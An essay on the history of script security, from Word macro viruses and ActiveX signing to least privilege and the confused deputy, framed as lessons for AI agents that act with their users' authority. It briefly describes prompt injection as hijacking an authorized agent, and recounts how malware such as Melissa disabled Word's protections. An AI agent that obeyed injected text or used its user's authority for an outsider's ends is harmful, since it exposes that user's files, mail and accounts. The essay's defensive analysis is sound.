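# What Office Macros, ActiveX and Browser Extensions Teach About Giving Scripts User Authority

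## What it means for a script to act with its user's authority

Office macros, ActiveX controls and browser extensions are small programs that run inside a larger one, such as a word processor or a web browser. People began to receive them in the 1990s, in documents, on web pages and later from add-on stores, and mostly did not think of them as programs. But on an ordinary desktop computer, such a program could often do everything its user could do, including reading and changing files, sending mail, using any website the user had logged in to, and starting other programs. These powers are the user's authority, and AI agents now hold the same kind. Attackers used macros, controls and extensions to exploit that authority. Over some thirty years, vendors responded with warnings, signatures, permission lists and sandboxes, and eventually refused to run some code without prior approval.

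"Script" is a loose word for macros, ActiveX controls and browser extensions. A macro is a small program, stored in an Office document or template, that automates the application. It might reformat two hundred tables or pull figures from another file, and it travels with the document. An ActiveX control is a Windows software component, usually native machine code, that a web page or document can load and command. Microsoft began promoting these controls in 1996, when web pages on their own could do little more than show text and pictures.

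A browser extension, such as an ad blocker or password manager, is third-party code that a person installs in the browser, where it can read or change pages and use browser functions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a model with tools, credentials and an objective, and then chooses its own actions to pursue that objective.

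Vendors had reason to make all of these powerful, because a weak add-on is hardly worth having. A password manager that cannot read the login page cannot fill it in, and an agent with no access to the calendar can only suggest a time for the meeting. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) illustrates the choice with the card game Solitaire. As an ordinary application, Solitaire gets all of the player's authority. As an applet, a program confined so tightly that it has virtually no authority, it would be "isolated and mostly useless", unable even to offer to save the score in a file the player chooses.

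### How the operating system decides

Windows decides what a program may do based on the account it runs under. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, when a user logs on, the system checks the password and produces an access token, which records the account's identity, the groups it belongs to and any special privileges it holds. Every process that runs on the user's behalf gets a copy. Windows checks the token each time the program touches a protected object such as a file, according to Microsoft's *What Are Access Tokens?*. An ordinary token identifies the account but does not record what the user started the program for, so Windows treats requests from Word, a game and a macro inside Word the same way.

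Scott Culp wrote in 2000, in the first of Microsoft's *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, that a running program can do anything "up to the limits of what you yourself can do". He gave the example of a program that opens every document on the computer and changes the word "will" to "won't".

This law still applies to later versions of Windows, even though they separate administrators from standard users. Johansson considered the effect of that separation in *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* (2008). On Windows 98 and Windows Me, any program had full control of the computer. On newer systems, a standard account protects the operating system from the programs that run under it, but it does much less to protect the user. A standard user can read their own bank files, love letters and confidential company data, so a program running under that account can read them too, without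 elevated rights.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for power that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user" (the "user" here is the program). They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens or stays shut depending on who approaches it. On Unix, and in much the same way on Windows, a program opens a file by calling `open()` with the file's name and presents no credential. The call succeeds or fails according to who is running the program, and the program cannot specify which of its rights to use or for what purpose.

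### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The contrary ideal is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protection that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason is that a program with few rights can do little damage through accident or error. Least privilege also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold the misused privilege and need to be audited.

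Systems rarely achieve least privilege in practice, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes. Part of the difficulty is that the privilege a program needs depends on how its user tells it what to do. The Solitaire paper, by Miller and colleagues, compares two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives only the file names and has to open the files itself. Since the user might have typed any name, `cp` needs the right to open any file the user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the two files and passes `cat` direct access to them. `cat` therefore needs rights to only those two files, but Unix currently gives both programs all of the user's rights.

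A program with too much privilege can do damage even if it has no bugs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recalls an episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, which was stored in a directory named SYSX. A user could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

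Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The routine that wrote the output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when the staff granted the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. It was a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

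The obvious fixes do not work. Checking for the directory name would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and checking for BILL would leave the next sensitive file unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a reference to the output file instead of typing a name, much as the shell does for `cat`. A user with no right to BILL would have no reference to it to give.

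With macros, extensions and agents, the roles are usually reversed. The rights belong to the user, and the outsider is whoever wrote the document, page or message that the program reads. The structure is the same, however, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 1988 term, because an agent also separates the person who requested a task from the software that holds the credentials.

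### Malicious scripts and hijacked ones

A script's author may have written it to do harm. Or the author was honest, and somebody else takes the script over later by feeding it hostile input. Hardy noticed both: he called the Trojan horse, a harmful program that the victim runs in the belief that it is useful, the "companion problem" to his own. Solitaire could go bad either way too. A corrupt copy could search the player's email for secrets to sell, and a sound copy with an exploitable bug would let an attacker do the same. For a hijacked AI agent, *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a compact formula: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." (The usual way to hijack an agent is prompt injection, text in material the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction.)

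Checking who wrote a script is a good precaution against malicious authors but almost useless against hijacking, where the author is trustworthy. Limiting what the script can access helps in both cases.

### A mail merge with rights to 40,000 files

In a hypothetical example, the office manager of a veterinary practice sends out 300 vaccination reminders each spring. A macro in the letter document reads names and addresses from a spreadsheet and writes the finished letters into the document, which she prints and posts. To do this, the macro needs to read one file and write to another.

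Her account can open 40,000 files, including those on the practice's shared drive, and has a mailbox. Her browser is logged in to the practice's bank and keeps the cookie that proves the login in her profile folder, where other programs running under her account can read it. (Browsers differ in how well they protect such files, and this example assumes one that does it badly.) The macro has access to all of this, but it needs only two of the files and neither the mailbox nor the bank.

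Suppose she found the macro on a website of free templates, and its author had slipped in twenty extra lines. The letters still come out correctly, but the extra lines copy the salary file, email the template to her contacts under her name, and send the bank cookie to a stranger.

Now suppose the macro's author meant no harm, but added a feature that pastes a file's text into a client's letter if the notes column for that client contains the file's name. The practice has never used this feature. But clients enter their own details through a web form that feeds the spreadsheet, and one who has found out where the salary file is types its name into the notes box. As with Hardy's compiler, the outsider supplies only a file name. The macro opens the file because the manager is allowed to open it, and letter 212 goes out with everybody's pay in it.

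### What five controls would change

Vendors have tried five main controls on such scripts. The table shows what the macro could reach under each, assuming that 6,000 of the files, including the spreadsheet, the letter and the salary file, are in the manager's Documents folder.

| Control | Files in reach | Mailbox | Bank session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | yes | yes |
| Consent prompt, once she clicks "allow" | 40,000 | yes | yes |
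| Signature from a publisher she accepts | 40,000 | yes | yes |
| Permission manifest that lists her Documents folder | 6,000 | no | no |
| Sandbox, with the two files passed in | 2 | no | no |
| Block by default | 0 | no | no |

A consent prompt, a dialog that asks her to allow or refuse the macro, lets her say no but gives her little basis for refusing. She opened the document to send her reminders, and a question about macros in general doesn't reveal the twenty extra lines. With the honest macro, "allow" is the sensible answer, and the salaries still leak. A separate prompt for each file would at least have shown her the name of the salary file before letter 212. But prompting that often produces what Miller and colleagues call "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes", whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection that people would apply "routinely and automatically".

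Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes a plan for Windows to ask the user, as phones do, when an app tries to reach files, the camera or the microphone. Windows would also run only properly signed apps by default, and the changes would arrive in phases. This would be a real departure from the rule that a program can do whatever its user can. But the prompts apply to apps, and a macro runs inside Word, so it would presumably inherit whatever access the user had already given Word.

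A digital signature shows who published a program and that nobody has altered it since. In Microsoft's list of laws, Culp compared running a program to eating a sandwich. Even when a friend offers it, you would want to know whether she made it or found it in the street. A manager who accepted only macros signed by her professional association would have avoided the free template. The signature would not prevent the hijack, because it covers only the macro and the attacker's text is in the spreadsheet.

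A permission manifest, a file in which the author lists the functions and places a program wants to use, limits what a macro can do if the system enforces the list. A macro that produces paper letters doesn't need a mailbox or a bank, so the manifest can leave both out. Files are harder to restrict because the macro's author cannot know what the manager calls her spreadsheet or where she put it. The manifest therefore has to name a whole folder, which also contains the salary file. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse version of this problem in AI agents. A phone app generally has one purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. But if a user tells an agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, the agent needs permission to open that page and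 write in the comment box, and nobody knows this until the user types the request.

A sandbox keeps a program from using files, networks or functions that nobody has granted it. *Running restricted* describes a Windows option that runs a program with a cut-down token, so that it cannot open the user's profile folder, where her documents and cookies are kept. This would keep the macro away from the bank session but also from the client list, so something has to pass the two files in, as with the `cat` command. If a trusted part of the system displays the dialog for choosing a file, outside the sandbox, the manager's choice can also serve as permission to open that file and no other, and she answers no extra questions. Miller and colleagues report on two working systems, CapDesk and Polaris, that apply least authority by tying permission to what the user selects. Under such a scheme, the honest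 macro could not open the salary file, whatever a client typed into the form. A malicious macro would still have the names and addresses of 300 clients, and could send them away if the sandbox left it a network connection.

Blocking by default means that a macro does not run unless someone has approved it beforehand. This follows another of the 1975 principles, fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder justified by what happens when someone gets a rule wrong. In a system that refuses access by default, the mistake tends to shut out a legitimate user, who soon notices, while in one that allows access by default it lets an intruder in, perhaps unnoticed. Christodorescu and colleagues add that most users never change a default, so a safe one reduces the damage at scale. At the veterinary practice, a block would stop both the free template and the legitimate macro, so the reminders would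 not go out. Somebody would then unblock the document to send the letters, and the macro could again reach 40,000 files.

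## Word macros and the first macro viruses, 1994 to 2000

In the mid-1990s Word ran the macros in a document without asking, and some started as soon as the user opened the file. Most people didn't know this, because they had learned that viruses came only in programs. Documents also moved around an office more than software did, because several people would write and edit the same file.

### How a document could hold a program

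Word's macro language at the time was WordBasic, a version of the beginners' language BASIC. A WordBasic macro could open, change and save files, as a person could from Word's menus. It could also call routines in the Windows libraries, so it could do much more than word processing.

Word also had several ways of starting a macro without a command from the user. *Winword Macro Viruses* (1996), a bulletin from CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer incident team, lists them. A macro named AutoOpen ran when the user opened the document containing it, and AutoClose ran when the user closed it. AutoExec ran each time Word started. If a macro had the same name as one of Word's own commands, Word ran the macro instead, so a macro named FileSave replaced the Save command on the File menu. These features had legitimate uses. A law firm's letter template, for example, could ask for the client's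 name whenever someone began a new letter.

Word kept its general-purpose macros in normal.dot, the Normal template, on which it based every new document by default. Macros stored there worked in every document the user opened. When the user opened an infected document, an automatic macro copied itself into normal.dot, and from there it copied itself into other documents as the user saved or closed them. Ducklin (2022) recalls in *That didn't last!* that a user who opened one infected file could end up with nothing but infected files. The user would then pass the virus on with every document sent to a colleague or customer.

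Officially, only templates could contain macros, but this gave no real protection. According to Muttik (1999), in *Macro Viruses*, Word 6 and Word 95 checked a single bit inside the file to decide whether to look for macros, regardless of whether its name ended in .doc or .dot. A virus could therefore save somebody's letter as a template and leave .doc in the name. The letter looked the same as before, and Word ran the macros in it.

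Macros themselves were much older. Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet, had perhaps the first widely known macro language, and researchers had shown long before that a 1-2-3 macro could copy itself from file to file. But the language was simple, and Muttik explains that it could reach files only through the program's menus, so the user would have seen the infection happen on the screen. A Word macro could copy itself out of sight. O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses* says antivirus researchers were puzzled that viruses did not take off in 1-2-3 or in WordPerfect, a rival word processor, and suggests that virus writers were perhaps just waiting for the right application. Muttik's explanation seems better for 1-2-3, though it does not account for WordPerfect.

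### McNamara's demonstration and Concept

In early December 1994, a rumour spread that opening an email titled "Goodtimes" would infect the computer. Most experts scoffed because looking at data did not run anything, and the rumour was a hoax. Later that month, McNamara's *Document Macro Viruses* showed that a document could nevertheless carry a virus. The paper explained how one would work, and its Word version contained a working example. When a reader closed the file, an AutoClose macro copied itself into normal.dot and then infected other documents as the reader closed them. Dialog boxes announced each step. Without them, a reader would have seen little more than Word saving a file, which many people would have taken for the automatic save.

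The example did no damage, but McNamara listed what a hostile author could add. A macro could delete files, copy them to a network location for someone to collect, or email them to an outsider through MAPI, the Windows interface for mail programs. An Excel version followed ten days later, and McNamara (1994) called it "quick and dirty" in *Excel Document Macro Viruses (DMVs)*.

As a remedy, he proposed that applications ask before running an automatic macro, and that vendors turn this prompt on by default. Word's existing controls were awkward. A user could hold down the Shift key while opening a document to keep its automatic macros from running. Word also had a command to disable automatic macros, which Microsoft's developer manual recommended giving at startup. But according to a Microsoft support note of November 1994, giving the command at startup stopped only AutoExec. To stop the other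 automatic macros, the user had to issue the command from inside a macro.

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in the summer of 1995. An infected document contained four macros. When the user opened it, AutoOpen copied them into normal.dot and named one of the copies FileSaveAs. From then on, whenever the user chose Save As, the virus wrote itself into the document and saved it as a template. On its first run, the virus displayed a dialog box containing only the digit 1. Another macro was named Payload, the usual term for the harmful part of a virus, but it did nothing.

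According to Muttik, Concept soon became the most widespread virus to date. Microsoft unwittingly helped spread it by sending hardware manufacturers an infected CD-ROM for testing Windows 95, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95*. Microsoft said that fewer than 0.5 percent of the Word users who called for help were reporting the virus.

Microsoft called Concept the "prank macro". In a document of 31 August 1995, Microsoft (1995) told customers that it caused no data loss and was merely "an annoyance". That description was fair, but another virus writer could replace Concept's empty macro with any code. By February 1996 CIAC was warning of FormatC, which tried to format the hard drive, and Hot, which waited about two weeks and then erased the contents of each document as the user opened it.

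### A warning about every macro

Microsoft's first remedy for Concept was a Word document containing macros. When the user opened it, an AutoOpen macro removed the virus, offered to search the hard drive for infected files, and installed protective macros in the Normal template. One of these was named PayLoad. Concept checked for a macro of that name before infecting a computer and stopped if it found one, so the tool also prevented later infection by Concept. Like the virus, the tool relied on users opening a document that ran code immediately.

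A tool made to remove one macro virus was of little use against the next. Microsoft's later tool, ScanProt, could still identify only Concept by name, but it also installed macros that warned the user when a document contained any macros. Microsoft built this warning into Word from Word 95a (version 7.0a) onwards. In Word 97 it was on by default and let the user enable the macros or open the document without them. McNamara had asked for much the same feature in 1994.

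Word did not show the warning for files in the user's template folders. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Word Macro Viruses* explains that Microsoft assumed users knew these files and that the files were safe. This assumption was too generous, because macro viruses copied themselves into the Normal template.

Some antivirus companies tried to stop macro viruses by targeting only automatic macros, which nearly all the known viruses used. In *Possible Macro Virus Attacks and How to Prevent Them* (1996), Bontchev argued that such defences would fail because a virus did not need automatic macros to replicate. It could take over a menu item, toolbar button or keyboard shortcut and run when the user next used it. Concept already used this method to infect documents through the Save As command, and CIAC had found no way to stop Word from letting macros replace commands. Bontchev thought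 the problem mostly affected generic products, which look for suspicious features. Scanners that search for specific known viruses were less exposed, but they had to be updated as new viruses appeared.

The number of macro viruses was growing fast. According to *Big Macro Attack*, the newsletter Virus Bulletin listed 530 of them in April 1997, and in a survey that year by the National Computer Security Association they accounted for 80 percent of virus attacks on the companies questioned. By September 1999 Muttik put the number at about 5,000.

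### Melissa and the Word 97 warning

Office 97 replaced WordBasic with Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), which Microsoft intended as a common macro language for all its products. The old automatic macros still worked, and VBA added many event handlers, which are routines that run when an event occurs, such as a document opening. A VBA macro could also start and control other applications, of which the most useful to a Word virus was Outlook, Microsoft's mail program.

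On 26 March 1999, someone posted a Word document containing the Melissa virus to the newsgroup alt.sex and described the document as a list of passwords for pornographic websites. Whalley (1999), in *Melissa*, analysed the virus and found its programming "almost entirely uninteresting". Like earlier macro viruses, it spread through the Normal template, but it also started Outlook, logged on as the user, and emailed the open document to the first fifty entries in every address book it could read. The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the user's name, and the message said the attached document was the one the recipient had asked for.

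A message sent to fifty entries could reach far more than fifty people, because company address books often listed whole groups under one entry. As Melissa infected other files, it began mailing those files too, and some were confidential.

Through the mail program, the virus spread in minutes as far as earlier viruses had spread in months of people swapping files. CERT/CC (1999), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of computer attacks, received its first confirmed reports on Friday 26 March. By Monday the virus had reached more than 100,000 computers, and over 300 organisations had reported infections. One site received 32,000 messages in 45 minutes. Whalley puts the figure for one large organisation at between 400,000 and 500,000 messages in under three hours, after which it shut down its mail servers. Microsoft had only two of its five inbound mail servers running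 that weekend.

Microsoft nevertheless told customers that Word 97 would protect them. In its *Word macro virus alert "Melissa Macro Virus"*, the company said that the macro warning was on by default and that choosing to disable the macros would make the virus harmless. This was literally correct. CERT/CC agreed that nobody could catch Melissa without opening the attachment and permitting macros to run. (It noted one exception, a flaw that might let unpatched copies of Word 97 trust macros in templates, but Whalley considered that flaw irrelevant to Melissa.) So on nearly all of those 100,000 computers, somebody had either switched the warning off beforehand or read it and clicked "enable". CERT/CC did not report how many cases there were of each.

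Both mistakes are easy to understand. One question in Microsoft's list comes from a user who never shares files and is tired of the constant prompts. Microsoft advised against turning them off, then explained how to do it. People who had kept the warning saw it over a document from someone they knew, apparently sent at their own request. They were supposed to refuse to enable the macros unless they were certain what the macros were for. But as CERT/CC (1999) noted, a user who opened the document with macros disabled and checked Word's list of macros would find nothing there. Melissa's code was in an event handler, which appeared only in the Visual Basic editor.

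If a user wrongly enabled Melissa's macro, it first lowered Word's security settings so that macros in future documents would run without any notice, according to CERT/CC. It could do this because it ran with the user's authority, which included the right to change those settings. Whalley reports that in Word 97 the virus turned off the macro warning and the prompt that appeared before Word saved changes to the Normal template, and greyed out the menu item for inspecting macros. In Word 2000, he reports, it set security to the lowest level and greyed out the option for raising it. Microsoft conceded further down its alert that the virus disabled Word's protection once it ran.

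### Signed macros in Office 2000

Microsoft already had a stricter scheme for Office 2000, which it described in a white paper that March (Microsoft, 1999). Office would check macros' digital signatures using Authenticode, a technology Microsoft had introduced for ActiveX controls. The macro author's software computed a hash, a short number derived from the macro code, and encrypted it with the author's private key. Office decrypted the hash with the matching public key and computed a new one from the code. If the two matched, nobody had altered the macros since the author signed them. The signature did not cover the document's text, so people could edit a signed document without invalidating the signature.

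What Office did with the result depended on a security level. Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects* gives the rules, the main ones of which were these:

| Macros in the document | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Disabled without a message | User decides | Run |
| Signed by a source on the trusted list | Run | Run | Run |
| Validly signed by an unknown source | Run only if the user adds the source to the trusted list | User decides | Run |
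| Signed, but the signature fails the check | Disabled with a warning | Disabled with a warning | Run |

Word 2000 shipped with macro security set to High because most macro viruses spread through Word documents. (Microsoft's later article *Signing Office Objects* gives Medium as the default for Office 2000, which presumably refers to Excel and PowerPoint.) At High, an unsigned virus like Melissa, attached to a friendly message, would not have run, and the recipient would not have had a button to enable it. Microsoft said it removed that choice because people carelessly dismissed the old warning.

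The scheme relied on honest authors signing their macros. Companies had years of unsigned macros, and Microsoft offered the Medium setting partly to keep these working, but Medium again asked users whether to enable macros. On High, a user could not run a macro from a new source even once without ticking the box to always trust that source. Office also trusted all installed templates and add-ins by default, so the folder exemption remained, although a user or administrator could now remove it.

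Microsoft acknowledged that malicious code could still lower the security level or add its own author to the trusted list if a user allowed it to run. On Windows NT 4 and Windows 2000, but not on Windows 95 or 98, administrators could prevent this by moving the settings to a part of the registry (Windows' central store of settings) that ordinary accounts could not change.

### ILOVEYOU and the Outlook update

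The next big outbreak began in early May 2000, when people received an email with the subject "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment named LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The .vbs extension marked the attachment as a program in VBScript, another relative of BASIC, but University of Queensland (2000) warned that the computer might hide the extension, making the attachment look like a text file. Opening it ran the script through the Windows Scripting Host, a part of Windows that executes such files. Word's macro settings didn't apply because the script was not a macro in an Office file.

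The script had the same authority as a Word macro but did more with it. ILOVEYOU mailed itself to every entry in every Outlook address book, whereas Melissa had stopped at fifty entries. It also overwrote certain types of files on local and network drives with copies of itself, so victims had little hope of recovering them. By the afternoon of 8 May, CERT/CC (2000) had reports of more than 500,000 affected systems at over 650 sites. The centre advised people not to run code received by email, whoever sent it, unless they knew first-hand where the code originated.

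Microsoft had made one earlier attempt to deal with attachments. Microsoft's *Outlook E-mail Attachment Security Update* describes a 1999 patch that made users save executable attachments to disk before opening them, which the company called "an extra chance to consider the safety of the attached file". It did not apply to Word documents. (Whether it covered .vbs files is unclear: the article includes them in the list of affected types and later exempts them.)

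The update that Microsoft announced on 15 May 2000 and released in June went much further. Outlook now blocked attachments of file types that could run code, including scripts, and users could not override the block. Only administrators could relax it, and only if their organisation kept its Outlook security settings on a server. The update also turned off most scripting inside messages and set Word, Excel and PowerPoint to their high security modes. In Office 97, however, high security still meant only that users saw a prompt to choose whether to run the macros.

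A second part, the Object Model Guard, controlled what other programs could do through Outlook. When one tried to read the address book or send a message, Outlook asked the user for permission. According to Microsoft's *Developer Information About the Outlook E-mail Security Update*, when a program tried to send mail, the Yes button stayed inactive for five seconds, while No worked at once. Permission to read addresses lasted for at most ten minutes. Programs could no longer press Outlook's Send button or answer the warning by simulating keystrokes. The prompts appeared even for programs with a valid signature.

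This was a better question than the Word 97 warning because the user learned that a program was trying to send mail, which somebody who had only opened a document had good reason to find odd. The restriction also applied to both legitimate and malicious programs, which brought it closer to least privilege than anything Microsoft had done with macros. But it covered only mail and addresses, so a macro that got past Word's settings could still delete any file its user could delete.

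In the announcement by Microsoft (2000), Steven Sinofsky, the head of Microsoft Office, called the loss of functions an "unprecedented step." The company's own press service asked him in an interview why Outlook had not had these protections from the start, and he answered that software makers could not prepare an update before they knew what attackers would target (Microsoft, 2000). His answer seems inconsistent with the record, since McNamara had named mail sent by a macro as a danger in 1994 and Melissa had demonstrated it fourteen months before the update. A Microsoft product manager gave another reason in Computerworld's *Microsoft Secures Outlook*, saying the company had worried that security features would take away much of Outlook's appeal and functionality.

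Software that synchronised Outlook with handheld organisers now set off warnings, and some companies' custom programs stopped working. ITPro Today's *The Trouble with SP2 for Microsoft Office 2000* complained that Microsoft had broken an implicit promise to developers that their programs would run unhindered if they used the interfaces it provided. The article added that the guard would stop ILOVEYOU from spreading, "assuming the user answers 'No' to the prompt".

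## ActiveX and signed code, 1996 to 1998

The macro signatures that Office 2000 checked came from a system Microsoft had built for its web browser three years earlier. Internet Explorer 3, released in August 1996, could download an ActiveX control named in a web page and run it on the visitor's computer. Following a link was therefore enough to bring in a stranger's program, whereas a Word virus ran only after someone opened a document, and the visitor had to decide immediately whether to run the control.

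### From a web page to native code

A page asked for a control with an OBJECT tag, which gave the control's identifying number, an address to download it from and some starting values. Johns (1996), in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls*, and O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* describe what Internet Explorer 3 did next:

1. The browser checked whether the control was already installed. If so, it skipped to step 5.
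2. Otherwise it downloaded the control and looked for a digital signature.
3. If there was no valid signature, the outcome depended on a security setting. At "high", the default, the browser refused the control and gave the user no way to accept it. At "medium" the user could accept or refuse. At "none" the control installed itself silently.
4. If the signature was valid, the browser displayed the publisher's certificate (except at "none") and the user decided. By ticking a box, the user could also accept all later controls from the same source.
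5. The browser loaded the control into its own memory and ran it with all the user's rights.

The browser also checked whether the control's author had marked it as safe for web pages to start and script, but this check did not limit what the control's code could do.

The answer had to be yes or no because most controls were native machine code, which runs directly on the processor. Once such a control was running, it could use Windows functions like any other program, or even try to manipulate the hardware, and the browser could not intervene. Li Gong, the security architect at JavaSoft, Sun Microsystems' Java division, challenged Microsoft on this in the RISKS Digest (1997), an online forum about computer hazards. He asked how anyone could set up Windows 95 so that a control could read and write files in C:\tmp and nowhere else.

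The browser also did not check the signature again after installation. Johns explains that it treated an installed control as safe even if nobody had ever signed it. Bingley concluded in the magazine Software Futures in April 1997 that someone who had browsed at "medium" or "none" and wanted the protection of "high" would have to wipe the computer first.

### What an Authenticode signature proved

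Authenticode checked controls the same way it later checked Office macros, with a public key that matched the publisher's private key. But anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be a well-known company. The browser therefore needed a certificate, a statement by a third party (a certificate authority) that the public key belonged to a named publisher. The publisher attached the certificate to the control along with the signature.

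VeriSign, an American company, was the first authority to issue these certificates. An individual paid $20 a year and supplied a name, address, email address, date of birth and Social Security number, which VeriSign verified. A company paid $400 and usually gave its number from Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting firm. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Authenticode* (1996), VeriSign also looked up the company's rating for financial stress. Applicants had to pledge not to sign malicious code, but neither Microsoft nor VeriSign inspected the code.

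A valid signature proved that somebody holding the publisher's private key had signed this exact file, but not quite who had written the program. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the RISKS Digest (1997) that anybody could strip off a signature and add their own, so a signature was at best a recent endorsement. He thought an endorsement was more useful, since most people care more about whether their company's computer department has approved a program than about who wrote it.

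### Microsoft's case for accountability

Microsoft defended signed code by comparing it to boxed software sold in shops. Boxed software also had full access to the buyer's computer, and buyers were protected largely by knowing who published it, since a publisher with a name and address has a reputation to lose and can be taken to court. Programs on the internet came without a box, so Authenticode would supply the publisher's name and a seal that was harder to counterfeit than shrink-wrap. Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) conceded that this would not keep out bugs or malice, but predicted that accountable publishers would increasingly offer code as trustworthy as boxed software.

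Microsoft said that a sandbox was the right approach in many cases, and Internet Explorer used one for applets, small web programs written in Sun's language Java. But Microsoft claimed that richer programs needed more than a sandbox could offer. Its competitors seemed to agree, since both Sun and Netscape had announced that they would use signatures to let Java applets out of the sandbox.

Authenticode also compares well with existing practice. Netscape's Navigator 3 accepted plug-ins, which had much the same power as ActiveX controls, without checking them for signatures. Refusing unsigned code by default was strict for 1996, when many copies of Word still ran any macro in any document.

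Microsoft was less clear about what accountability meant in law. It assured developers in its FAQ that signing code "does not imply liability", although federal law prohibited the intentional distribution of malicious code. Bob Atkinson, the architect of Authenticode, wrote in a RISKS posting that signers were "most certainly taking explicit responsibility" as publishers. David Hopwood, a security researcher, asked in reply whether that covered damage from an honest bug. He doubted it, and suspected that if it did, most publishers would have to think hard before signing anything else.

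### McLain's Exploder

On 17 June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer in Seattle, posted a control called Exploder on his website, at first without a signature. It waited ten seconds, then shut down Windows 95 and, on computers whose power management allowed it, switched off the machine.

Two people who tried Exploder in August reported the results to a security mailing list. Gonzalez (1996) used a test version of Internet Explorer 3, which warned him that the control was unsigned and then that its data might be unsafe. He clicked "yes" both times and the computer shut down. When he repeated the test, the signature warning did not appear. Woods (1996) used the finished version with its default settings. The browser showed a message that it would not display the content, to protect his computer. He clicked "OK", and Exploder shut the computer down anyway.

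Woods had probably installed the control on an earlier visit. According to Johns, at the "high" setting the browser displayed the same message if an installed control's author had not marked it as safe. It then ran the control and withheld only the page's starting values and scripts, which Exploder evidently did not need.

On 23 August McLain signed Exploder with an individual certificate from VeriSign, so it could get past the "high" setting if the user accepted it. Garfinkel's *Deadly Controls* gives McLain's account of what followed. VeriSign asked him to take the control down and cancelled his certificate when he refused. His lawyers then frightened him into removing it. Garfinkel put a copy on his own site, still signed with McLain's key.

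A certificate authority revokes a certificate by adding it to a list of certificates that should no longer be trusted, and browsers are meant to check this list before accepting a signature. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check it, and O'Reilly notes that its users could still go to McLain's page and get the full effect of Exploder. Version 3.0.1, released soon afterwards, could check the list if the user's security setting called for it, and then reported that the control had no valid certificate. This helped only people who had not yet installed Exploder, because the browser never rechecked an installed control.

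Revocation was still unreliable five years later. In 2001 VeriSign issued code-signing certificates in Microsoft's name to an impostor, then revoked them. Microsoft's software supported the standard procedure for checking for revocations, but according to Microsoft's *Response to Inaccurate Crypto-Gram Article on VeriSign Certificates*, a defect in how VeriSign constructed its certificates kept the procedure from working. Microsoft had to release new software to deal with the impostor's certificates.

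Microsoft and VeriSign were angry with McLain. They thought he had broken his pledge and was passing off Exploder, a real attack on people's computers, as a demonstration. Supporters of ActiveX thought the system had worked as intended, because everybody could see who had signed the hostile control and VeriSign had withdrawn his certificate. McLain replied that he had been restrained, since the same control could have reformatted the disk or planted a virus. Other critics of ActiveX added that people had avoided worse harm only because he was so open about it.

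I think the critics are right about what Authenticode contributed. McLain had posted Exploder openly two months before he signed it, so nobody needed a certificate to find him. The episode is much weaker evidence about deterrence. The O'Reilly book reports no known case of anyone secretly releasing a malicious signed control. In August 2000 the CERT Coordination Center brought together twenty experts, whose report, *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000), found that very few overtly malicious controls existed and said that Authenticode gave as much protection against them as anyone could reasonably expect. The prospect of exposure may have deterred attackers, but they also had Word macros, which needed no certificate.

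### The Quicken demonstration

On 28 January 1997 the Chaos Computer Club, a group of hackers from Hamburg, appeared on German television with an ActiveX control that could steal money. German banks required both a personal identification number (PIN) and a transaction number (TAN) for online transfers, but the control needed neither. Debora Weber-Wulff, who taught at a technical college in Berlin, explained the method in a message, which Arachelian (1997) forwarded to another mailing list as *Another ActiveX hole (fwd)*.

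When the victim visited the page, the control looked for Quicken, a program for managing personal finances. If it found Quicken, it added a transfer to the payments waiting to go to the bank. The next time the victim sent the payments with a valid PIN and TAN, the bank carried out the whole batch, including the added transfer, as one transaction.

Weber-Wulff discussed remedies with her class. Requiring a separate TAN for every payment would have exposed the extra payment, but banks sent out only fifty TANs at a time and many small companies paid their bills in batches. The only solution the class found was to forbid browsers to run any control without express authorisation, which she thought would defeat part of the purpose of ActiveX. She took some comfort in knowing that the bank could see which account had received the money.

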